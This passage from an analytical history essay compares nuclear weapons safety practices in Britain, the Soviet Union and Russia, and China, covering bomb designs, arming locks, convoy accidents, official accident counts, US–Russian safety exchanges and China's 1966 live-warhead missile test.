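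The visitors also came before Sandia had learned much of what it later knew about safety. The first WE.177 reached the Royal Air Force (RAF) in September 1966, eleven years before the first American bomb with the complete system of strong and weak links.

Britain's nuclear weapons programme remains closely tied to America's. Its submarines carry American Trident missiles, and its next warhead will sit inside an American aeroshell, the casing that protects it on re-entry. *Dependent Deterrent?*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that the missile and aeroshell set the warhead's basic parameters, though the British and American designs need not be identical.

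### From steel balls to a one-point-safe bomb

British designers built Violet Club under pressure and largely on their own. The RAF received it in the late 1950s as a stopgap until a hydrogen bomb was ready. Its core was a thin, hollow shell containing more than enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction if a fire or collision crushed it. Aldermaston's designers filled the hollow with steel balls, eventually 133,000 of them, and closed the hole with a plastic bung. The shell could not collapse as long as the balls were inside.

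Ground crews had to drain the balls before a flight, so the bomb was live before the aircraft left the runway. The RAF would not fly it on exercises, and no crew could safely land with it aboard. Preparation and take-off took at least half an hour. In cold weather the balls could freeze together, so Aldermaston supplied an electric blanket. In 1960, according to a later press report, someone removed a bung and the balls poured over a hangar floor. The RAF had asked to store the bombs upside down to prevent this. Aldermaston was nearly certain that the balls would prevent a nuclear explosion but could not guarantee it without a trial. Burt reports that Aldermaston also insisted on being consulted before anyone moved the weapon. It forbade taking the assembled warhead by road.

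The balls were a crude safety device, but the large uranium bomb that the Americans tested in 1952 had a similar one, a removable chain in its hollow core. Violet Club is therefore weak evidence that newcomers are more careless than the first developer.

The WE.177 was much safer. In March 1962 Britain tested a new implosion system, code-named Cleo, in Nevada. Walker describes it as inherently one-point safe. A refined version, tested that December, needed no mechanical safety device in the core. This mattered because the WE.177's nuclear material was sealed inside the bomb, whereas crews stored the cores of Britain's first two types of bomb separately. Setting off the WE.177 took at least five separate inputs or actions, along with the right electrical power and release conditions from the aircraft.

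Officials also involved the Ordnance Board, which assesses the safety of weapons, from an early stage, whereas they had asked it to review earlier bombs once the system was finished. Walker attributes the change to the many kinds of attack in which the bomb had to work, which made its fuzing complex and safe handling harder to achieve. The British were solving a problem with their own design, and nothing in his account suggests that the Americans recommended the change.

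It is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from the agreement. Cleo was a British design, so the clearest American contribution was a place to test it. Britain also ran its own safety experiments at Maralinga in Australia between 1959 and 1963, subjecting weapon assemblies to fire and explosion. Since Violet Club was an emergency weapon, almost any successor would have been safer. Still, without testing in Nevada, the designers would have had less evidence that the new system worked.

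### A key instead of a code

Permissive action links were available to Britain in principle. In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser, formally recommended them to the Defence Secretary, Denis Healey, arguing that the government needed "ironclad" control of its weapons. The Royal Navy took offence and replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders in difficult circumstances, according to *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, by the BBC producer Meirion Jones. Neither the Navy nor the RAF fitted the links.

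Jones also found out how crews armed the WE.177. They opened a panel held by two screws, which a coin or thumbnail could turn. Inside, they used an Allen key to set dials for the yield and the height of burst. Then they put a key of the kind used for bicycle locks into the arming switch and turned it 90 degrees. There was no code, and no second person had to turn another key. The RAF kept these bombs until 1998.

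Jones quotes no argument from the RAF. An anonymous contributor to *WE177*, a thread on a pilots' forum, writes that the bomb needed no "dual key" because Britain alone owned it. This is weak evidence of official thinking, but it fits the history. Worry about weapons within reach of allied troops was a major reason for the American locks. Sole ownership would not have addressed Zuckerman's concern, which was control over Britain's own forces. The contributor also describes a rule that nobody could be alone with the weapon, and a formal handover from the store to the loading supervisor and then to the aircrew. If that is right, Britain relied only on custody rules, which the Americans combined with a lock.

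For submarines, the ministry had a more practical reason. In 2007 it said that a Trident launch required a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150, so safeguards of this type were "not relevant" (quoted in AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007). UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* confirms that British Trident still has no such links. The US Navy long took much the same view. Its submarines were exempt until the 1990s, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet. If so, American submarines also lacked these links when the Royal Navy refused them in 1966.

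The British decision suggests that an acquirer's armed forces can reject a safeguard out of pride. It is poor evidence of ignorance, because ministers had heard the argument for the safeguard from their own adviser. A coded lock would have made little difference in a crash. On Walker's account, even without one, a person with only the bicycle key could not have set off a WE.177 on the ground.

### An icy road and an unsecured container

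On 10 January 1987 a convoy was taking six WE.177 bombs from Portsmouth to a naval depot at Dean Hill. On a narrow lane near West Dean in Wiltshire, a car stopped to let the lorries pass. The third carrier, which held two bombs, slid on the ice. The verge gave way, and the lorry toppled onto its side in a field three feet below the road. The fourth, which also held two bombs, skidded and stopped with its front wheels off the road.

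Cullen and Burt give the fullest account of what followed. Protesters who had been tracking the convoy got through the security cordon. Specialists from Aldermaston advised on whether it was safe to move the lorries, and a 50-ton crane lifted out the overturned one the next morning. It was towed to the depot, arriving 18 hours after the accident. Inspectors found the bombs safe to move and store. A board of inquiry concluded that everyone had followed the rules and taken adequate care, and blamed nobody.

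The weather and the road can explain this accident without any failure of safety culture. An earlier one at Brüggen, an RAF base in West Germany, is harder to excuse. On 2 May 1984 a Land Rover was towing a WE.177 on a trailer when the bomb's container slid off, fell about a metre and rolled. X-rays showed what looked like a crack in the explosive. Aldermaston's team identified it as a normal joint between tiles and declared the bomb safe to move after three weeks of investigation.

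Nobody had tied the container down. The inquiry found that staff had long been moving unsecured containers regularly, that the unit was short of people and equipment, and that nobody had told higher authority. It found seven men negligent, including two officers who knew that staff were breaking rules, and the RAF removed both officers from their posts. Much of this is what Sagan would expect. However, the RAF investigated thoroughly after the bomb fell, and the inquiry held officers responsible as well as lower ranks.

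### The safety committee and the Oxburgh review

Britain has had a Nuclear Weapons Safety Committee since 1959, nine years before Sandia set up its independent safety group. In 1996 all 12 members came from outside the ministry, though four had once worked there, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The committee's budget was small, about £37,000 a year in the early 1990s, according to a minister's answer in Hansard.

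The committee took part in decisions, but it only advised and could not stop an operation. Before the first WE.177 could travel by road to an RAF base in 1966, the committee reviewed and accepted the arrangements, and the Prime Minister then gave permission. Ministers made the final decision, and they also wanted the bomb in service. Britain still had more than the United States did in 1990, when the Drell panel recommended a similar committee, so the first developer could have learned from the acquirer on this point.

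Drell's report led to a British review under Ronald Oxburgh, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser. His group was to examine British weapons "in the light of any relevant aspects" of the American report, according to Hansard (1991). Like Drell's panel, it looked at how safety was organised as well as at the weapons.

Oxburgh's review reached much more reassuring conclusions than Drell's. According to Hansard (1992), it found that procedures were effective and "rigorously inspected", and that no weapon in service or planned needed significant redesign. Its main complaint about transport was that the lorries were mechanically unreliable. Britain was buying the same Trident missile whose warhead layout had worried Drell's panel, yet Oxburgh's group expected it to be about as safe as its predecessor, Polaris, and in some ways safer. The group made its approval conditional on a completed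 British safety case. The difference between the reviews may be partly because the British warhead was a separate product, and partly because Oxburgh worked for the ministry whose weapons he was reviewing, whereas Congress had commissioned Drell.

The organisational recommendations had more effect. The group proposed a formal design review of every weapon system every seven years and a "champion" to audit safety work across the ministry. Hansard (1994) records that the ministry set up a nuclear weapon safety group in January 1993. By July 1996 the ministry had carried out 18 of the 20 published recommendations. It declined to involve the weapon designers in every inspection and thought it was too early to plan the safety case for a future weapon.

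Britain learned from the Drell report, an American study that led it to examine itself and change how it managed safety. It did not need the Mutual Defence Agreement to do so, since the report was unclassified and any nuclear state could read it. Political pressure also contributed. Members of Parliament were asking whether the inquiry would cover Drell's concerns, and one asked whether the ministry would stop moving weapons until the inquiry was finished.

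### From no accidents to 110

In 1966 the MP Philip Noel-Baker asked for a list of nuclear weapon accidents. Walter Padley, a Foreign Office minister, replied that there had been "no accidents or mishaps involving British nuclear weapons", according to Hansard. Every official count since has included at least one.

| Year | Who counted | Total | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | A Foreign Office minister | 0 | "Accidents or mishaps" |
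| 1992 | Oxburgh's group | "Some twenty" | Accidents and lesser incidents since 1960 |
| 2001 | The Defence Secretary | 7 | Accidents only |
| 2003 | The Ministry of Defence | 26 or 27 | Accidents, lesser incidents and false alarms |
| 2017 | Burt | 110 | Also factories, submarines, other ships, aircraft and security |

Padley's answer was wrong by any ordinary meaning of "mishap". The ministry's own 2003 list, which Nukewatch's *UK Nuclear Weapon Safety* reproduces, includes a carrier that overturned in Lincolnshire in 1960 after its brakes failed, and two further transport problems in 1963. He may not have known about these, because units often kept early records only in local logbooks, if at all. But a former convoy commander recalled having to notify Downing Street in the early 1960s after a lorry carrying a nuclear weapon ran away down a hill in Reading and hit the front room of a terraced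 house. That event is missing from the 2003 list too.

The count rises from seven to 26 mostly because of how events are defined. Oxburgh defined an accident as damage or suspected damage to a weapon that created a hazard or might have impaired safety. An incident was a less serious event that had to be reported for safety reasons or because the press might notice it. The 2003 list has seven accidents, 12 incidents, and notes on six more false alarms and a jammed component on an aircraft carrier, which makes 26, although Burt counts 27. The Defence Secretary, Geoff Hoon, explained in Hansard (2001) that the overturned lorry of 1960 is listed as an incident because it happened before the current reporting system and nobody could tell how to classify it.

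Burt counts a wider range of events, 110 in all: 14 in production, 22 on the road, 8 in storage and handling, 45 involving submarines, ships and aircraft, and 21 breaches of security. Leaving out production and security still gives 75. These include 24 accidents to nuclear-armed submarines, which the 2003 list omitted and censors removed from the published Oxburgh report. But some of the ships and aircraft in his count were capable of carrying nuclear weapons and may have had none aboard. His total measures how often something went wrong across the weapons programme and is a poor guide to how often a bomb was in danger.

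Disclosure explains the rest. The ministry released the 2003 list only after a six-year campaign by the *Guardian* and a ruling by the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who saw no threat to national security. The United States had published its first list in 1968. Even the released entries are thin, and a foreign navy or air force would learn from them what happened but seldom why. The Brüggen entry mentions the unsecured container, but the only follow-up it reports is the RAF's removal of a toolbox that had dented the bomb. It leaves out the habitual rule-breaking and the seven men found negligent. An entry for 1988 describes a road accident with an empty convoy without mentioning that a car driver died.

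Inside the ministry, the unit holding a weapon writes the first report of any mishap, so the system depends on units to report honestly, as it does in the United States. The ministry began a central database only in 1993 and classified it secret, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1996). Cullen and Burt wrote in 2018 that no central record exists. They may mean that no record covers the whole history, since the database covered at least part of it.

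The ministry maintains that the safety record is good. Hoon told Parliament that no British weapon had ever released radioactive material or suffered damage that risked a leak or an explosion. Cullen and Burt count 12 cases of damage to a weapon and seven events with some risk of an unintended nuclear detonation. In its standard reply to journalists, the ministry makes a narrower claim, that no accident with "Defence Nuclear Material in the UK" has come near to releasing radioactivity. This wording excludes Brüggen, which was in Germany, and evidently Windscale too, although the reactor there was making material for bombs. It may well be true that no weapon has released radioactive material, but this is weak evidence of a good safety culture, because the bomb at Brüggen released none either.

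Since 2003 most new figures have come from freedom of information requests. They show 180 convoy incidents between 2000 and 2016, including breakdowns, wrong turns and minor collisions. Edwards (2023), in *Revealed*, reports a record 44 in 2017 and a total of 40 from 2019 to 2021, including two crashes, one causing minor injuries. The drop may reflect fewer journeys during the pandemic or different logging as much as safer driving. The ministry had also begun to black out the dates, which it used to publish. It argued that they would help adversaries work out the warheads' maintenance schedule and help protesters disrupt the convoys.

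As of January 2026, the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* named the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator as the provider of "independent assurance" for the nuclear programme. The regulator is part of the ministry. Internal reviewers can be frank. For example, the ministry's nuclear safety board, DNESB (2007), found safety behaviour "generally appropriate" but listed eleven significant issues. Burt wants an outside regulator to take over. He also wants quarterly public reports on all accidents above the lowest level of the international scale that civil nuclear plants use.

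## The Soviet Union and Russia, by copying and by inheritance

The Soviet Union based its first atomic bomb on a stolen American design. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki two months later, according to The Independent. The following year the physicist Yuli Khariton wrote the requirements for a Soviet bomb of similar construction. The bomb weighed 4.7 tonnes, and engineers tried out its mechanisms in drops from aircraft before the nuclear test, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*. The test took place in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* calls the device a near copy of the American one and puts its yield at about 22 kilotons.

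Fuchs could pass on only what the Americans knew, and in 1945 they knew little about bomb safety. The Nagasaki bomb took off with its core already inside, and the separate core capsule that later protected American crews came in with post-war models. Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946, more than ten years before sealed pits made accidental detonation a serious engineering problem. A faithful copy of the 1945 bomb was therefore about as unsafe as the original.

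Soviet leaders had their own reasons to store nuclear warheads apart from missiles and aircraft, and did not need to be taught the practice. Stalin's security chief, Lavrenty Beria, ran the bomb project, and for years the Kremlin was reluctant to let ordinary military units hold warheads, so special custodians held them instead. Even in Cuba in October 1962, the warheads for the medium-range missiles were kept in a depot miles from the launch sites. Warheads stored separately cannot explode in a bomber crash or a silo fire, so the leadership's distrust of the army also made accidents less likely.

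### How Washington passed on the idea of a lock

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Some of his officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would do as much damage as one launched on orders from Moscow.

The Americans shared the idea of permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, fairly openly. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke publicly about them at an arms control symposium in Michigan. American scientists raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at disarmament meetings, and in 1963 officials raised it directly with the Soviets. They explained that the locks existed and what they were for, but handed over no drawings.

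That was probably enough, because the early permissive action links were electromechanical combination locks, which a country able to build a hydrogen bomb could also make. The Soviet Union later put coded locks on its weapons, with the codes under the control of the General Staff. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, judged in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that Soviet safeguards against unauthorised launch were stricter than American ones.

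It is harder to show that the American hints caused this. The Communist Party feared disobedient officers long before McNaughton's speech and might have ordered locks anyway. Britain was America's closest ally, yet the Royal Navy refused the device after hearing the same argument from the British government's scientific adviser. In both countries, the acquirer's attitude to its own officers probably mattered more than its access to American ideas.

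### Ding on simple and complex devices

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses this episode to build a theory of when a nuclear state will share safety and security technology with a rival. He argues that it depends on how complex the technology is. Once a rival hears that a simple device exists and roughly what it does, its own engineers can work out the rest, so the state that shares the idea reveals almost nothing about its own weapons.

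More complex devices are much harder to share. An environmental sensing device or an advanced permissive action link is closely tied to the warhead's firing system. Explaining how to fit one takes tacit knowledge, so specialists from both sides have to talk at length about things they normally keep secret. The sharing state may reveal its own designs or help its rival build a more usable weapon. The receiving state may have to reveal its designs too, and may suspect that a foreign device contains a hidden way to disable its arsenal.

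Ding argues that a political decision to help can overcome these fears only if the two countries' scientists have already worked together on something less sensitive. Through that work, they learn how to explain a problem without disclosing a secret, and each side gains some reason to trust the other.

He tests the theory on four cases in which the United States considered helping another nuclear state. It shared the simple idea of the lock with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s without much previous cooperation. It declined to share complex devices with China and Pakistan, with which it had little technical cooperation. It shared much more with Russia after 1994, when cooperation was extensive. Differences in cooperation are easier to see because the giver is always the same and the technology in the three later cases is roughly similar in complexity.

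But Russia also differed from China and Pakistan in having an enormous arsenal, a collapsing economy and, for some years, a government that wanted friendly relations with Washington. These differences could have produced both the scientific cooperation and the sharing. None of the four cases involves a complex device that Washington withheld from a country despite close technical cooperation, which would be the strongest evidence against the theory. The United States is also the only giver in these cases, and its laws and secrecy rules may not be typical.

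RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a related lesson from the Soviet case, that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The PAL case is weak evidence for this, because a public speech could convey most of what mattered about the device. The later work with Russia is better evidence.

Ding's theory explains whether a device crosses a border, but not whether the people who receive it report their mistakes or let an outsider stop their work. There was little sign of either practice in the Soviet period.

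### A false alarm and a reactor without a backup

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported the launch of one US missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre near Moscow. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he was not certain he was right.

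Investigators later traced the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle to the satellite. The system had gone into service the year before, at a time of high tension with Washington, and it wasn't ready. Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not filling in his log during the alarm. He later said that rewarding him would have embarrassed the people responsible for the system. This is close to what Sagan predicts, except that Petrov reported the alarm up the chain of command and engineers worked on the fault.

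American equipment failed in similar ways to Soviet equipment, and the larger difference was in who could find out about the failures and ask questions. In November 1979 a training exercise tape at NORAD produced a false picture of a massive Soviet attack, much as a test tape had in 1962. The press reported the 1979 alarm within days, and two senators published an investigation the following year. The Soviet public learned about Petrov only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

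An earlier accident at sea shows a weakness in the hardware too. On 4 July 1961, K-19, the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles, lost coolant from one of its reactors in the North Atlantic. The reactor had no backup cooling system, so crewmen went into the compartment and welded together an improvised one. It worked, but eight of the men died of radiation sickness within weeks. The authorities swore the survivors to secrecy, and the accident did not become public for almost thirty years.

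The Soviet navy had hurried K-19 into service to catch up with the Americans. No outside body could stop a submarine from sailing without backup cooling, and officers who wanted to learn from the accident had no open record to study. However, haste alone might explain the missing system. The American accident at Goldsboro had happened less than six months earlier, so 1961 was a poor year for safety in both countries' military nuclear programmes, and K-19 does not show that the Soviet Union had failed to adopt better American safety practices.

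### The arsenals of 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, three of the new states besides Russia had strategic nuclear weapons on their territory.

| State | Strategic warheads, roughly | Carriers | Last warheads left for Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,900 | 176 long-range missiles and several dozen bombers | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,400 | 104 long-range missiles and 40 bombers | April 1995 |
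| Belarus | 81 | 81 mobile missiles | November 1996 |

Thousands of shorter-range weapons had also been based outside Russia, and Moscow had moved the last of them back to Russia by May 1992. That month, the three states promised in the Lisbon Protocol to give up nuclear weapons.

Ukraine was briefly the world's third-largest nuclear power on paper, but it never ran the arsenal. Moscow kept the launch codes, and the warheads stayed in the care of the defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which had stored, moved and maintained them under the Soviet Union. Ukraine claimed ownership for a time and asked officers on its soil to swear loyalty to Kyiv. In 1993 Russian officials warned that warheads in Ukraine were in dangerous condition, which Ukraine denied. Moscow wanted the weapons back and had reason to exaggerate the danger, but the dispute over who could service the warheads was itself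 a safety problem.

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited nuclear weapons and gave them up, but they are poor tests of whether an acquirer inherits safety habits, because the weapons' Soviet custodian, the 12th Main Directorate, never left. Russia inherited the directorate together with the weapons laboratories, their files and their staff, so the officers responsible for the weapons had already worked for the previous owner and had little to learn from it.

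They did lose their budget and the political order around them, and they had more warheads than ever to move. The risk Sagan feared most from domestic unrest, a hurried convoy or an unpaid guard, was therefore real in Russia in the early 1990s. But the withdrawal ended without any publicly known nuclear detonation or major release of radioactive material. That fits the idea that habits can survive a change of state if the organisation survives, but several years of good luck could also explain it, and much of the equipment that made the journeys safer came from America.

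### Blankets, railway cars and conversations

In late 1991, Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the two senators who proposed it, to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Russia Matters (2017) notes the political risk on both sides, since the United States was about to fund institutions that had aimed weapons at it. Most of the help was equipment. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* describes a demonstration at Sandia in May 1992, where American engineers showed Russian officers armoured Kevlar blankets that had stopped a bullet. Agreements on the safe transport, storage and dismantling of warheads followed.

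Equipment of this sort takes little expertise to use. A soldier can put a blanket over a warhead without understanding ballistics. Other items needed more discussion. To design a container for plutonium cores that would survive a crash or a fire, the Americans had to know the size and heat output of Russian cores, which was sensitive information.

The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) began with such conversations. In December 1992, on the sidelines of a meeting at Los Alamos, Russian specialists asked to talk about dismantling warheads. The US government took months to respond, and meanwhile Sandia set up a million-dollar account from its own weapons budget and started seminars with the Russian laboratories. By the end of September 1993, the two sides had 40 small projects, worth $500,000 in all, and several hundred Russian specialists had met Americans. Formal negotiations then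 took only three rounds in 1994, according to Paul White of Los Alamos, who took part.

White's account, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), supports Ding, and so does that of Evgeny Avrorin, a leading Russian weapons scientist. Avrorin traces the trust back to 1988, when the two countries measured each other's underground nuclear tests. The Russians worried that American measuring cables would also pick up secret electromagnetic signals from the bomb, but at first they could not explain this without revealing something sensitive. Eventually the two sides agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement didn't need. Ding thinks cooperation teaches this kind of skill.

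But the roundtable also contains evidence for a simpler explanation, that political goodwill in 1993 may have made the scientific cooperation possible. Rady Ilkaev, from the oldest Russian weapons laboratory, gives much of the credit to political leaders, whose approval removed most of the bureaucratic obstacles. The laboratories could start without a treaty, but they still needed permission from the State Department and the Russian atomic ministry.

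The *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) allowed the US and Russian governments to exchange only unclassified information. It covered dismantling, protection of warheads "through external means", and rules about what to publish on warhead design. A joint committee of officials from each country's energy and defence departments ran the programme by consensus. Each country was to cover its own costs, though Russia mostly could not in the 1990s.

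These limits matter for Ding's argument because the agreement let the Americans explain containers, sensors and handling procedures, but not the internal design of a strong link. Russia certainly received far more than a concept, and may have received complex technology, but the exchange stopped well short of the most complex safety devices inside the warhead. Cooperation widened what the two sides could share, but it is unclear whether any amount of trust would have extended that sharing to the warhead itself.

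A typical product was AMIS, a Russian system for monitoring a warhead's condition inside its container. Sandia had developed a similar system, and each laboratory tested the other's. A follow-up project called TOBOS then tried out versions for storage sites, road vehicles and trains at a Russian defence ministry institute near St Petersburg, with the 12th Main Directorate taking part. The ministry later installed some of the technology in its own facilities. Here foreign help reached the people who looked after the warheads, which was unusual in the programme.

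The monitoring work was at least as much about theft as about accidents. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, lists the aims of a related test site in Moscow as monitoring the security of stores, detecting unauthorised entry and keeping better inventories. Olga Vorontsova, who worked on the Russian side of the exchange, recalls that insider terrorism had been unthinkable in the Soviet Union. Soviet custody had relied on the loyalty of its staff, which could no longer be safely assumed in the new Russia.

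Nunn-Lugar's equipment and WSSX's conversations cannot be neatly compared, because the participants did not keep them separate. Meetings accompanied the equipment and also led to equipment contracts. German Smirnov, who co-chaired a WSSX working group, credits WSSX with delivering railway cars and tools for emergency teams. Rodion Voznyuk, from another laboratory, says the scientists disguised some joint projects as Nunn-Lugar work to get the money.

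### Did habits cross over?

The Russian specialists thought that the Americans were ahead in safety hardware, and Ilkaev gives this as his reason for wanting to visit Sandia. He also says that Chernobyl had already convinced most Russian weapons specialists that rules were not enough and that technology should reduce the scope for human error. If so, a Soviet disaster had changed their attitude before the Americans arrived.

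Arkady Brish, a veteran Soviet weapon designer, gives the Americans more credit. He believes his side would have wrongly neglected the subject without the discussions. Everyone at the roundtable had worked on the exchange or helped to arrange it, so they had reason to think well of it. Some were frank about their motives. Yuri Barmakov, who directed Sandia's counterpart institute, admits to "curiosity and materialistic interest" at the start, because even small contracts were a great help at the time.

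The best test came in June 2000, when American weapon engineers met their Russian counterparts at Sarov, the closed city where Khariton's team had built the first Soviet bomb. It was the first formal exchange to deal directly with the dismantling problems that the Russians had raised in 1992. John Ruminer, who led the American group, came away confident that Russian safety procedures were as rigorous as American ones, with equally burdensome paperwork. The Americans presented a solvent that dissolves high explosive stuck to other warhead parts, and the Russian specialists called it a gift. The Americans had supplied a missing technique to an organisation that was already disciplined.

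One workshop is weak evidence, since hosts show visitors their best work and written procedures may differ from practice. But Ruminer was an experienced weapons engineer with no obvious reason to flatter the Russians, and his judgement is hard to reconcile with the idea that good habits in the weapons laboratories had to come from the first developer.

Incident reporting changed much less. The agreement referred to exchanging accumulated experience, and a 1997 workshop in Sarov dealt with responding to accidents and handling damaged weapons. But the agreement's list of subjects did not include past accidents, and it created no shared record of them. Outside the exchange, the old secrecy persisted. In August 2019 an explosion during a missile test at Nenoksa, on Russia's northern coast, killed several people. The American Security Project's *Nuclear Safety in the Post-INF World* reports that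 the state nuclear company, Rosatom, took two days to explain the accident, while nearby radiation monitoring stations stopped transmitting. The defence ministry claimed that no radiation had escaped, though the city of Severodvinsk had recorded a rise in radiation.

According to the same commentary, eleven reported incidents aboard Russian nuclear vessels between 2000 and 2019 killed at least 163 people. Of these, 118 died in the sinking of the submarine Kursk in 2000, which began with a torpedo explosion, not a reactor fault. These figures concern the navy and are weak evidence of how carefully the 12th Main Directorate treats warheads. The Russian armed forces may handle some dangerous things well and others badly, as the US Air Force did in 2007.

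Independent oversight of Russia's military nuclear sites weakened in the 1990s. After 1991 Russia had a civilian nuclear regulator with some authority over these sites, but in 1995 President Boris Yeltsin transferred that authority to the defence ministry. At the time, the Americans were paying for containers and fences and holding seminars with the operators. They had no say over whether anyone outside the ministry could inspect a Russian warhead store, and an exchange between the two countries' weapon-makers was never likely to give them one.

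### How the exchange ended

Accounts differ about when WSSX ended. According to the roundtable, the agreement lapsed in 2005, while Ding dates its end to 2007, and Sandia ended the remaining work by 2009. Kostenko, Rubanenko and colleagues were still describing equipment developed under it in *Multi-aspect System for Measurement of Attributes of Fissile Materials and Explosives* (2007), so work evidently continued after the agreement lapsed.

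The participants blame several things. After 2000 the programme took on arms control, counterterrorism and jobs for scientists, and more laboratories and officials became involved. The new subjects were closer to secrets that Russia would not share. Russian officials told their laboratories in 2003 to sign no new contracts. In 2006 Washington asked for extra documents on liability and intellectual property, and the lawyers were still arguing about them two years later. The original agreement had already barred the side that received information from suing over any damage caused by that information.

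By then Russia had less need of the money. Barmakov says his institute had become more interested in the science by the early 2000s, just as the cooperation was slowing down. Individuals did trust each other, but that trust was not strong enough, or common enough among officials, to keep the programme going when governments lost interest.

Little nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia was left by 2026. The original Nunn-Lugar agreement with Russia had expired in 2013, and Moscow had ended most joint work on securing nuclear material at the end of 2014, after its annexation of Crimea. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, expired in February 2026. The technology from TOBOS may still be in use at Russian military sites. Neither government ever chose to use the methods that the laboratories developed for verifying that a warhead has been dismantled.

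Experienced weapons specialists are hard to replace. In London in December 1995, an American official asked Lev Ryabev, Russia's deputy atomic energy minister, what worried him most about maintaining warheads without nuclear tests. He answered "People". His concern was that small changes would creep into the weapons, and that specialists who had never designed or tested one might not see the danger. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies records a similar worry about the contacts between the two countries from David Nokes and Paul White, who helped to start the exchange. Many of the people who built those contacts have retired or died, and no programme is introducing their successors to each other.

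## China after Soviet help ended

China began its nuclear weapons programme in January 1955 with Soviet help. Soviet specialists helped to set up the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which contributed to the early weapons work, and most Chinese nuclear scientists could study only with colleagues in the Soviet bloc. Nikita Khrushchev also promised the help that China needed to build a bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) dates this "broken promise" to between October 1957 and June 1959. In 1960 Khrushchev withdrew all technical aid, and China had to develop its own uranium mines, fuel processing, bomb design and test site (Graetzer, 2023, *China Explodes Its First Nuclear Bomb*). It tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

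China still had people who had trained abroad. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and has visited China some 40 times. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) notes that many leading scientists in the Chinese programme had studied physics in Europe or the United States. Wang Ganchang, who led the experimental work on the bomb, took his doctorate in Berlin in 1934. His training in physics was excellent, but it could not have covered how to look after a warhead because nuclear weapons did not yet exist.

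The Soviet advisers had little safety hardware to offer, since their own country still relied mostly on special custodians. China's leaders also kept nuclear weapons under close control, but for political reasons of their own. According to ThePrint, Premier Zhou Enlai sent the proposed timing of the 1964 test to Mao Zedong and seven other senior figures for review, and a direct telephone line linked him to the test site.

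### A live warhead over inhabited country

On 27 October 1966 China launched a DF-2 missile carrying a live nuclear warhead. It flew 800 kilometres to the Lop Nur test site in the north-west, where the warhead exploded with a force of about 20 kilotons, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica's *DF-2*. People lived under the flight path, and a faulty engine or fuse could have caused a nuclear explosion among them. Nautilus Institute's *1966 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000) reproduces an American military assessment that also describes the test.

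In his memoirs, Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the nuclear programme, describes a deliberate process that ended with Mao and Zhou approving the 1966 missile test. The leadership had planned a missile test for that year since shortly after the first bomb, and Zhou chaired the decisive meeting on 11 March, before the Cultural Revolution began. A popular account instead blames the Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, for an unauthorised launch. Kulacki (2015), in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, traces this account to a case study that cites a single source, an extract from these same memoirs. Time's *Red China Fire Arrow* suggested that the Cultural Revolution "needed a bang", but the planning began too early for that to explain the decision.

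Chinese histories attribute Nie's reported reasons to the leadership as a whole. Kulacki quotes a 2011 history by Tao Chun and Chen Huaiguo, which says that Chinese leaders feared attack by either superpower and doubted that a bomb alone would deter one. American or Soviet fighters could easily have shot down China's bombers, so China needed a missile. Our China Story's *China's first nuclear-armed missile successfully detonated* adds the technical reason that ground tests could not fully reproduce flight conditions. Kulacki also notes that China could not fire the missile over open ocean, as the United States had done.

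At the end of the March meeting, Zhou admitted that if the worst happened, it would be a crime against the Chinese people. Sagan cites the test as evidence for his pessimism, but it fits his theory of organisations rather badly, because the leaders knew about the risk and accepted it, and no careless unit hid it from them. The test also counts against Waltz, who expects fear of attack to make leaders careful, because that fear was the reason they took the risk. The main weakness in the evidence is that all the accounts of motive come from histories the Chinese state allowed, which independent scholars cannot check against the archives.

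### Unrest and the chain of command

The Red Guards did endanger the programme in other ways. They were commandeering trains across China, and managers at the nuclear complex in Qinghai telephoned Premier Zhou for help because they feared the Guards would take the train due to carry warheads to the test site. Nie also asked Zhou for an order to keep wall posters, public denunciations and mass protests out of the complex. This is close to the danger from domestic unrest that Sagan describes. Central control held, but it depended on Zhou having the time and authority to intervene.

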